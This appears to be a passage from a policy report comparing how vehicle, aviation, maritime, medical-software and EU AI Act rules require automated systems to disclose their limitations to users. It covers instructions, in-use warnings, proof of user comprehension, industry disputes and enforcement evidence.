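|---|---|---|---|
| UN Regulation 171 | The system's boundaries | Drivers, in writing and during use; the authority, before approval | Audit, track and road tests, and monitoring in service |
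| AI Act, Article 13 | Purpose, accuracy and foreseeable risks | The organisation using the system, in the instructions | Standards mostly unfinished |
| AI Act, Article 14 | Capacities and limitations | The person overseeing the system, by means the Act leaves open | Standards mostly unfinished |
| FDA guidance | The basis of each recommendation, including missing data | Clinicians, in the output or labelling | Usability tests "in some cases" |
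| 25.1302 | Information the crew needs for its tasks | Pilots, during flight | Evidence that trained crews can do the tasks safely |
| IMO standards | Source and validity of data | Navigating officers, during use | Tests of the equipment |

### Limits in the instructions

Under Regulation 171, a carmaker must supply free information, in addition to the manual, that a non-technical reader can understand. This information must explain the system's boundaries and what the car does when the system reaches or exceeds them. The carmaker must not mislead customers about the system's capabilities or level of automation. This last requirement would be relevant to a claim that a system works in all conditions.

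UNECE states in the introduction that neither the regulation nor the approving authority can guarantee that drivers review and understand these materials. A carmaker could therefore comply by showing drivers a video much like DeGuzman and Donmez's, which listed 41 limitations and worked no better than a video about the driver's responsibility.

Article 13 of the AI Act requires instructions that cover a system's purpose, its tested accuracy, and known or foreseeable circumstances that could reduce that accuracy or create risks. The instructions are for the "deployer", the organisation using the system. If a hospital buys software that looks for tumours, the instructions might warn that nobody has tested it on images from a particular scanner. The supplier can meet this duty by informing the hospital, but the doctor reading the scan is the one who needs the warning. The Act makes the hospital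 responsible for assigning oversight to people with suitable training, so whether the warning reaches the doctor depends on both the supplier and the hospital.

The FDA recommends that the software or its labelling describe the data behind the algorithm, so that clinicians can judge whether those data represent their own patients. It also recommends describing the results of clinical studies, including any groups of patients for whom performance is untested or highly variable. A doctor could learn, for example, that developers had tested a program on few patients over 80. But the developer may put this information in the labelling, where a busy doctor might not look.

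### Limits shown during use

A driver-assistance system under Regulation 171 must "aim to detect" its boundaries. If it detects that it has exceeded one, it must immediately notify the driver and stop assisting in a controllable way. UNECE explains that it uses "aim to" for requirements that a system should generally meet but may not always be able to. So a system that sometimes recognises fog too late would not necessarily break this rule.

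The regulation is much more specific about inattentive drivers than about systems nearing a boundary. Above 10 km/h, the car must give a visual warning within five seconds of the driver looking away, a stronger warning with sound or vibration within eight seconds, and an instruction to take control within 13 seconds. Within 18 seconds, it must begin a response that brings it to a safe stop. For an approaching boundary, the corresponding clause specifies only "appropriate lead time".

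Carmakers can choose between visual, audible and tactile signals for most messages about a system's limits. They must use a sound or vibration when lane keeping reaches its limits and a front tyre starts to cross a lane marking while the driver isn't steering. Carsten and Martens wanted an audible warning whenever lane keeping disengages, which could happen before a tyre starts to cross the marking.

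Regulation 171 also covers boundaries that a system cannot detect. The manufacturer must document each one it has declared and justify to the approving authority why failing to detect it does not make the system unsafe. Manufacturers must do this before a car goes on sale, whereas NHTSA asked Tesla which visibility problems its system could not recognise only after a series of crashes. The rule's main weakness is that it covers only declared boundaries. Manufacturers must consider a list of potentially relevant conditions when they establish these boundaries, but they cannot declare a limit they do not know about.

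The FAA says an automated cockpit system must inform the crew when it nears its operating limit or cannot operate at the level they selected. In the same guidance, the FAA suggests removing information when the data behind it are invalid, such as the guidance bars on the main display, to avoid misleading pilots. But some of the pilots in Sarter and Woods's experiment took minutes to notice that the bars were gone. Removing the bars is still better than showing false guidance, but a prominent message in their place would make the loss easier to notice.

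The FAA's advice also covers filtering, which the four rules from its design standard do not. The FAA warns that a display that automatically hides data to reduce clutter may hide something the pilot needs. If equipment removes data in certain emergencies, the manufacturer must show that the crew still gets the necessary information. This doesn't require the display to indicate that it has hidden something.

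The FDA recommends that medical software show "missing, corrupted, or unexpected input data values" for the patient. In one of its examples, a program recommends an antibiotic based on symptoms, recent hospital stays and earlier antibiotics. If the patient's hospital records are unavailable, the program could display "No hospital records found" instead of proceeding as if the patient had not been in hospital. The FDA's examples of unknowns do not include alerts that the software is designed to hide, so it is less clear whether a drug-interaction program should disclose how many minor interactions it filtered out.

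The IMO's standards address the problem on the Royal Majesty most directly. Under these standards, displays should indicate the source of their information and whether it is valid, mark data of doubtful integrity, and let the officer recognise immediately when the picture has frozen. A bridge display that followed them should not have presented estimated positions as though they came from satellites. But this works only if the display can read the sensor's status code, which the Royal Majesty's autopilot could not.

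Article 14 of the AI Act requires suppliers to deliver high-risk systems in a way that enables the people overseeing them to understand the systems' capacities and limitations, notice anomalies, interpret output correctly and remain aware of automation bias. The article does not prescribe any particular indication, so a supplier might put a warning beside each doubtful output or rely mostly on a training course.

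### Proof that users understand

The flight-deck rule comes closest to requiring proof. A manufacturer must show that qualified crews trained on the equipment can safely perform all the tasks associated with it, and the equipment's behaviour must be "predictable and unambiguous". EASA interprets "clear and unambiguous" to mean that a crew can read the information, understand it in the context of its task and act on it, so a legible symbol that pilots misinterpret would fail.

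The FAA recommends testing whether crews understand new symbols, remember them and can tell them apart from others. For new ways of managing what appears on a display, it expects tests in a simulator or in flight and does not accept analysis alone. It also suggests that icons should let pilots work at least as quickly and accurately as text labels would. If a manufacturer's icons fall short, it can instead show that the difference doesn't confuse crews or have an unacceptable effect on safety or workload.

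Manufacturers can argue that a new system resembles one already in service. But the FAA cautions that two features that were acceptable on separate aircraft may be incompatible on the same flight deck. The receiver and autopilot on the Royal Majesty's bridge were incompatible in this way.

Even for aircraft, the FAA considers it "not feasible to establish criteria for error frequency" in these evaluations. It notes that a test may produce no errors only because the scenarios were too easy, or may produce errors because they were unrealistically hard.

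Small samples are another obstacle. If the true share of pilots who misread a symbol is *r*, the chance that none of *n* pilots misreads it is

(1 − *r*)ⁿ

If about one pilot in seven would misread a symbol, a test with 20 pilots would still have about a 5% chance of finding no errors. To rule out a misreading rate above 1% with 95% confidence, a manufacturer would need to test about 299 pilots and find no errors. A pass mark is still possible, but a strict one would be expensive to test for every symbol.

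The other rules demand less. Regulation 171 requires messages "designed to actively encourage driver understanding". UNECE explains that it uses "designed to" where an authority can assess the design more readily than the performance. A carmaker can therefore satisfy an authority by explaining why drivers should understand its messages, without showing that a set proportion of them do. Drivers probably need such a comprehension test more than pilots do, because drivers can buy a car and drive away without any training on its automation.

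The FDA says only that developers may need usability testing in some cases. The statutory exemption depends on whether the software is *intended* to let clinicians independently review the basis for its recommendations, not on how often they succeed. A developer could provide everything on the FDA's list and still not know whether clinicians notice a missing test result.

Technical standards are supposed to fill in the detail of the AI Act. A company that follows an official "harmonised" standard is presumed to comply with the part of the law it covers. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing updated in October 2026, reports that the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. By October 2026, only one standard for high-risk systems had appeared, on quality management. The rest were still in development, so no official standard existed for deciding whether an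 explanation of a system's limits is good enough.

### Disputes over who should do the work

Regulators differ on how much they can leave to users. EASA writes that authorities used to accept designs known to contribute to errors because they expected training or procedures to compensate, and that this can often be inappropriate. It also rejects the idea that equipment should remove every risk. UNECE leaves the driver responsible for controlling the car at all times. It sees a need for better driver education and for a common design of messages and controls across manufacturers, but Regulation 171 imposes no requirements on drivers.

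In a 2026 paper for ICAO, EASA argues that users of AI systems need information about the systems' limitations and assumptions, and that "simply placing a human 'in the loop' is not enough". EASA says the human role must also be workable, with suitable training, alerts and means of recovery. IFATCA, the air traffic controllers' federation, goes further and wants operators to help design the tools.

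Developers of medical software have objected to the FDA's conditions. King & Spalding argued in *FDA's Final Clinical Decision Support Guidance* (2022) that the FDA had added conditions that do not appear in the statute. The law firm writes for companies that would benefit from a wider exemption, but others objected too. McCarty writes in *FDA reissues controversial CDS final guidance* (2026) that the 2022 version "set a dismal record for pushback". In the 2026 version, the FDA says it does not intend to enforce device requirements against software that gives a single recommendation if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software otherwise qualifies for the exemption.

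The FDA has been less flexible about software for critical, time-sensitive tasks. It does not consider such software to meet the condition on independent review, because clinicians are unlikely to have time for one. Lawyers writing in the National Law Review point out that many areas of health care could count as time-critical, so more products could be regulated as devices. The FDA's reasoning fits the evidence from driving, where information about a limit was of little use to people who had no time to act on it. Classifying a product as a device does not ban it, but can make it slower and more expensive to bring to market.

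Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, argues that the AI Act demands too much of high-risk systems, and that the 2026 amendment delayed the requirements without solving this problem. The delay helps suppliers, since it would be hard to prepare for requirements whose standards do not exist. But users will wait longer for information about the systems' limits. If a recruiter uses AI software to rank applicants, Article 13 will not require the supplier to explain the software's limits until December 2027, and even then the supplier will owe that explanation to the recruiter's employer.

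### Evidence of compliance

Nobody can yet have broken Articles 13 or 14, so no enforcement findings show how strictly authorities will interpret them. Regulation 171 requires manufacturers to monitor how their systems perform on the road. UNECE defines a "safety-critical occurrence" as a collision that happens while the system is switched on and either causes an injury needing medical attention or sets off safety equipment such as an airbag. This definition excludes cases where a driver misunderstands the system's limits but doesn't crash, so counting safety-critical occurrences would reveal little about how well drivers understand the system.

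The best-known enforcement case, NHTSA's investigation of Tesla, concerns an alleged safety defect. Its outcome may influence how carmakers design warnings, but it will not establish whether a carmaker has met a specific duty to disclose limits.

Thatcham Research's tests of speed-limit displays offer some evidence of what happens when a rule does set a number. One car showed the correct limit over the 90% of distance that the EU requires, but it was often wrong where the limit changed, which is when drivers most need the information. A regulator could make the same mistake by setting a pass mark for how often a system warns drivers of its own limits. Measuring how many ordinary drivers notice the warning, understand it and respond in time would be more useful.
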